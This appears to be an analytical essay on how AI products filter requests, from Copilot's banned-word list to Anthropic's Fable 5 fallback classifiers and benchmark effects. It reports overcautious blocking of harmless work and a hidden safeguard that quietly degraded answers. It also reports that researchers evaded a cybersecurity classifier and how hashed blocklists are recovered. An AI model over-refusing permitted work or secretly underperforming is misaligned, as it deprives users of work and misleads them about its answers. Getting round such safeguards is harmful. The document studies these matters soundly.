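Most products that filter a language model's output use a model that developers have already tuned to follow instructions and refuse some requests, so they are weak evidence about filters on models with only pretraining. The closest exception is the first version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from 2021, because OpenAI had trained its model to continue code and not to refuse requests. But products do show how a filter affects people's ordinary work, which controlled experiments rarely show.

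### Fixed lists of words

Copilot suggests the next lines of a program while a programmer types. NYU's *Banned* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a list of 1,170 terms built into it. Copilot would not respond to text containing any of these terms or make suggestions that included them. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

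GitHub stored the list as hashes. A hash function turns a word into a code that is hard to reverse, so nobody could simply read the list. But the same word always produces the same code, so people usually recover such a list by hashing many candidate words and keeping the ones whose codes match.

Dolan-Gavitt described GitHub's filter as "really just a list of bad words", and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. Almost every intervention triggered by those entries was unnecessary, because a program that mentions socialists, for example, harms nobody.

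Users later complained about more ordinary words. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a thread on GitHub's forum, they reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code that contained "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, where software has to sort customers by age and gender. Another said that Copilot shut down on most of a project's files. A filter that checks the input would have this effect, because a word in a file stays in the input for every later suggestion. Discarding a suggestion and generating another would not help, since the flag does not depend on what the model writes. The thread has only about ten posts, so it can't show how common the problem was.

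ChatGPT had a similar filter for people's names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five names that made ChatGPT show an error message and end the session, whatever the context. OpenAI had just unblocked a sixth, "David Mayer". The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which developers use to build on its models, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT product, not the model.

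ChatGPT had invented damaging claims about at least two of the people whose names were on the list. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed other people's misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the list, but told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

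Blocking a person's name also blocks every true sentence that names them or anyone else with the same name. While ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used it to sort a class list. A blocked name on a web page could also have stopped ChatGPT from working with that page.

Masking the name would have let the answer continue, but it might have been worse than stopping it. A model that is about to write a false accusation may accuse someone else if one name is masked, much as it may give the suspect in the crime novel a cleaver when "knife" is forbidden. The harm came from a false claim, and checking words against a list can't establish whether a claim is false.

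### Handing a conversation to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that switches models during a ChatGPT conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that when a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, the system may pass a message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such topics with more care (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system decides separately for each message, and the switch is temporary. Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

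This routing differs from fallback because OpenAI chose the second model for its manner, not for its lack of a dangerous ability. Turley was responding to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model, so a switch can annoy people even when the second model is no weaker.

Anthropic made fallback to another model a central part of a product when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Only a small group of vetted partners could use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's launch post, separate classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead.

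The effect can last longer than the flagged request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and switching back can trigger another fallback if the flagged request is still there. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including search results, files and its memory of earlier conversations, so they can flag text the user never typed.

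### The safety margin

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The post describes the margin for cybersecurity. The classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as asking for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as asking the model to find security flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. They also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Fable 5 answers a cybersecurity request only if it looks very clearly safe.

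The margin works like a lower threshold on the scorer. It catches harmful requests that the scorer rates as only slightly suspicious, but when harm is rare, nearly all the extra requests it flags are harmless. Anthropic's second reason for accepting this is that someone who finds a small gap in the classifier will probably reach only the requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

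Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. If that is right, a biologist in June 2026 lost little from the broad filter, because without it Fable 5 would not have been released yet and the biologist would have used Opus 4.8 anyway.

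Users objected almost immediately. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which retells a Fast Company article, mentions flags on sheep RNA data, shopping lists and CV editing. One user said the word "cancer" had set off the biology filter. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that typing "Hello" switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session.

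A greeting alone is unlikely to look like a biological threat, so the classifier may have reacted to other text in its input, such as stored notes about disease research. The published complaint doesn't include enough detail to confirm this. People tend to share the most absurd failures, so these examples show that the classifiers made obvious mistakes but not how often they made them. The Register asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and did not immediately get an answer.

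### How often Fable 5 fell back

Three published percentages measure different things. Anthropic's launch post says the safeguards trigger in under 5% of *sessions* on average. Developments Today says the fallback affects about 0.05% of *queries*, a figure it attributes to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate of 0.03% of traffic, but only for a separate safeguard for requests about building advanced language models.

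The figure of under 5% is the one to use, because it comes from Anthropic. The 0.05% figure does not appear in Anthropic's launch post or its later posts on the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It may come from someone misreading 0.05, the decimal form of 5%, as a percentage.

The two numbers could also both be correct, because each request in a session is another chance to raise a flag. If each request independently had a 0.05% chance of raising a flag, about 4.9% of 100-request sessions would have at least one. A coding session can be that long, but most chats are much shorter. With ten requests per session, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.5% of requests raised a flag, ten times the secondary figure.

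Both numbers include correct and mistaken flags, so neither is a false-alarm rate. The share of answers from the weaker model could also be higher than the share of requests flagged, because a conversation stays on that model after a switch.

Independent tests suggest that the flags clustered in a few subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions, but on only 2% of the tasks in its test of office work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, another testing company, found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. The article also reports a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming test.

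### What fallback saves over a hard block

An evaluator can compare fallback with a hard block on benchmarks with known answers. For fallback, the evaluator scores the weaker model's answers to flagged tasks, since a user of the app would receive those answers. For a hard block, the evaluator marks every flagged task as a failure, as if the system had stopped.

Vals AI published scores of both kinds, all as percentages. The June figures for Fable 5 come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and the September figures for its successor, Fable 5.1, come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

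| Model and test | Fallback answers counted | Flagged tasks marked as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14 | 74.92 | 0.22 |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18 | 55.56 | 37.62 |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 | 1.02 |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 | 5.99 |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 | 0.96 |
| Fable 5.1, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67 | 5.83 | 0.84 |
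| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 | 12.21 |

A hard block would barely have changed Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, which combines several kinds of professional work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers, and marking the flagged questions as failures dropped Fable 5 from second place to 94th. An operator who looked only at the Vals Index would have missed this drop, just as average fluency hid the damage that toxicity filters did to text in African-American English.

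The two models' Index scores are not comparable. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported 75.15% at launch but now lists 66.54% at the top of the page, which suggests that the company has since changed the Index.

The size of the saving depends on how well the weaker model does on the flagged tasks. Let φ be the share of tasks flagged, a the share of those that the stronger model would have solved, and b the share that the weaker model solves. Then

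loss from a hard block = φ × a
loss from fallback = φ × (a − b)

Fallback therefore saves φ × b, which is the last column of the table.

Vals AI's counts are enough to calculate b. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, 23 of 267 tasks involved fallback. The difference between the two scores corresponds to 16 tasks, so the system solved 70% of the tasks with fallback. Fable 5.1 alone solved 86% of the others. Even if Fable 5.1 could have solved all 23 flagged tasks, fallback lowered the score by only 7 tasks, or 2.6 percentage points.

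Fallback did less well on SRE Bench, a test of site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). Fallback took over on 195 of 262 tasks, and the system solved 32 of those, or 16%. Fable 5.1 handled the other 67 tasks alone and solved 28, or 42%. If Fable 5.1 would have solved the flagged tasks at the same rate, its score without safeguards would have been about 42%. A hard block would then have lowered the score by 31 percentage points, and fallback would have recovered 12 of them. The flagged tasks may have been harder, though, in which case the real loss was smaller.

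These scores may exaggerate how much a hard block hurts performance on long tasks. Vals AI's stricter score counts a task as failed if the second model helped at all, even if Fable 5.1 did most of the work. A program that is refused at one step can sometimes finish the task another way.

Results from other evaluators fit the same pattern. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Fable 5 scored 53% with fallback, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 was as accurate on the flagged questions as on the rest, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, so Fable 5 would still have led with a hard block instead of fallback.

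Agents' Last Exam tests long tasks that a model carries out with software tools. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted partly or wholly to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's overall pass rate was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5's 24.0%. With 35% of tasks diverted, the weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% would be 21.0%, not 22.0%, so the evaluators may have measured the 35% figure on a different set of tasks.

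Stopping a model in the middle of a task wastes the work already done. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on the analysis of biological data. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the analysis had begun. In a typical case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before the block. Those tokens cost about ten cents at Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, so the main loss is the unfinished analysis. LatchBio recommends turning on fallback to avoid losing progress, and notes that the safeguards blocked both dangerous and harmless tasks.

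These tests can't measure *a*, the unfiltered model's performance on flagged tasks, because outsiders could not test Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for a later model, includes one paired result. In a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap is small enough to be chance, and the page gives no margin of error. For cybersecurity and protein design, where the safeguards should matter most, the page lists scores only for Mythos 5.2.

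### A safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that deliberately made its answers less useful when a classifier detected a request about developing advanced language models. Fortune reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card but did not tell users when it happened. Anthropic was concerned that the model would speed up other developers who might not have comparable safety measures.

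If a product deliberately weakens an answer without telling the user, the user may rely on it. After a refusal, the user can rephrase the question, hire an expert or use another model. Users also can't report a mistaken intervention they don't know about, so the company loses a source of information about false flags.

Within two days, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden intervention with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it to find its limits. According to Anthropic, an invisible safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests and so cause fewer false flags.

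If that is right, telling users about an intervention makes needless interventions more common. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic gave no false-positive rates from before and after the change. By September, three months after the safeguard for language-model development became visible, Anthropic's help pages listed it among the safeguards with the lowest false-positive rates. Its rate was low compared with the rate for cybersecurity, but it may still have risen when the safeguard became visible.

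### What the safeguards prevented

Anthropic has published more about whether its safeguards can stop a determined attacker than about how much harm they prevent. For one set of cybersecurity tests, it configured Fable 5 to block flagged requests without fallback. The classifiers prevented any progress on the tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them.

Other tests did involve attempts at evasion. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, some of them disguised with publicly known techniques, and it complied with none. In an external programme that paid people to find weaknesses, more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal method of evasion. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

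These results describe how the safeguards perform under attack. Estimating the harm prevented would also require knowing how many attackers would have used Fable 5, whether its help would have made them more successful, and what they did after being refused. Anthropic's posts don't include any of this information, and some of it would be very hard to obtain.

One incident suggests that the number of blocked requests can be a poor measure of the harm prevented. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating a flaw. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

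Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. All eight that it named, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration. By the company's account, blocking this request would only have withheld what an attacker could already get from weaker models. Yet the gap in the safeguard led to the largest loss of usefulness in Fable 5's first month, when the model was unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the incident as minor, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

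### Retuning the classifiers

The classifiers have changed several times since the launch, sometimes becoming stricter and sometimes looser. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Nobody outside the company can therefore compare the added protection with the increase in false alarms.

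In August, Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards. Its classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules that separate allowed requests from restricted ones. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and research that could be used for harm.

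Anthropic's post confirms the reduction in fallbacks of about 85% that secondary reports mention. The figure comes from the company's own testing and covers only biology-related fallbacks across its products. A user who used to see one such fallback a day would now see about one a week. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 suitable for professional biology research.

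If the new classifier still catches everything the new rules restrict, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary under those rules. Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed. The new classifier may be better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, which would give the filter a better trade-off curve. The update may also have moved the filter to a less cautious point on the old curve. Anthropic describes the update in both ways, and the fallback figure alone isn't enough to determine how much each change contributed.

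Biologists also lost less capability than before when their requests fell back to another model. Flagged biology requests originally went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to the newer and more capable Opus 5. In the terms used above, φ fell and b probably rose.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to its system card, Anthropic designed its safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as before but to let the model now look for vulnerabilities in source code. Artificial Analysis found that the fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens across its Intelligence Index. The 8% for Fable 5 in June was a share of tasks, and a task may involve fallback for only a few of its tokens, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

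Developers retune such products often, so any benchmark score for them is temporary. Fable 5 with a hard block scored 55.56% on GPQA Diamond before the biology update, and it might score much higher now.

### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic later extended these safeguards to less capable models. Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released in September 2026 and recommends for most everyday work, is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so it has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic's help pages for the Opus and Fable models give these arrangements:

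| Flagged subject | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Risky biology research | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Developing advanced language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to an Opus model |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | May fall back |

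Opus 5's biology safeguards resemble those of Opus 4.8 and do not pass requests to another model. Opus 5.5 answers a biologist's ordinary questions itself but is designed to pass risky research requests to Opus 5. A more capable model can therefore restrict more requests than the model it replaces.

Fable 5.2 keeps the main fallback arrangement, sending flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The product page gives no fallback rate for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's developer documentation also lists the smaller models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having classifiers that can decline a request.

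Whether a user gets a fallback model or a hard block still depends on the product. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default. Its API returns a refusal, which users experience as a hard block, unless the developer has set up fallback. ChatGPT's name filter, by contrast, stopped responses in the app but not through the API.

Anthropic also varies the strength of its safeguards by user. Security teams and life-science organisations can apply to verification programmes that loosen the safeguards for their field. The September help page excluded Opus 5.5 from the cybersecurity programme, but the page for Fable 5.2 now includes it. Anthropic says it also considers signs that an account is trustworthy when it refines the Opus classifiers. Verification could remove many needless interventions for professionals without relaxing the filter for everyone else, but Anthropic has not published how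 many applicants it accepts or how their fallback rates change.

Some users also pay for requests that are flagged by mistake. Anthropic charges for a request even if a classifier for biology, distillation or language-model development stops it before any answer appears. Anthropic says this helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It chose to charge in these categories because they have its lowest false-positive rates. It does not charge for requests that the cybersecurity classifier stops before an answer begins. If that classifier stops an answer partway, the user pays for the input and the words already written.
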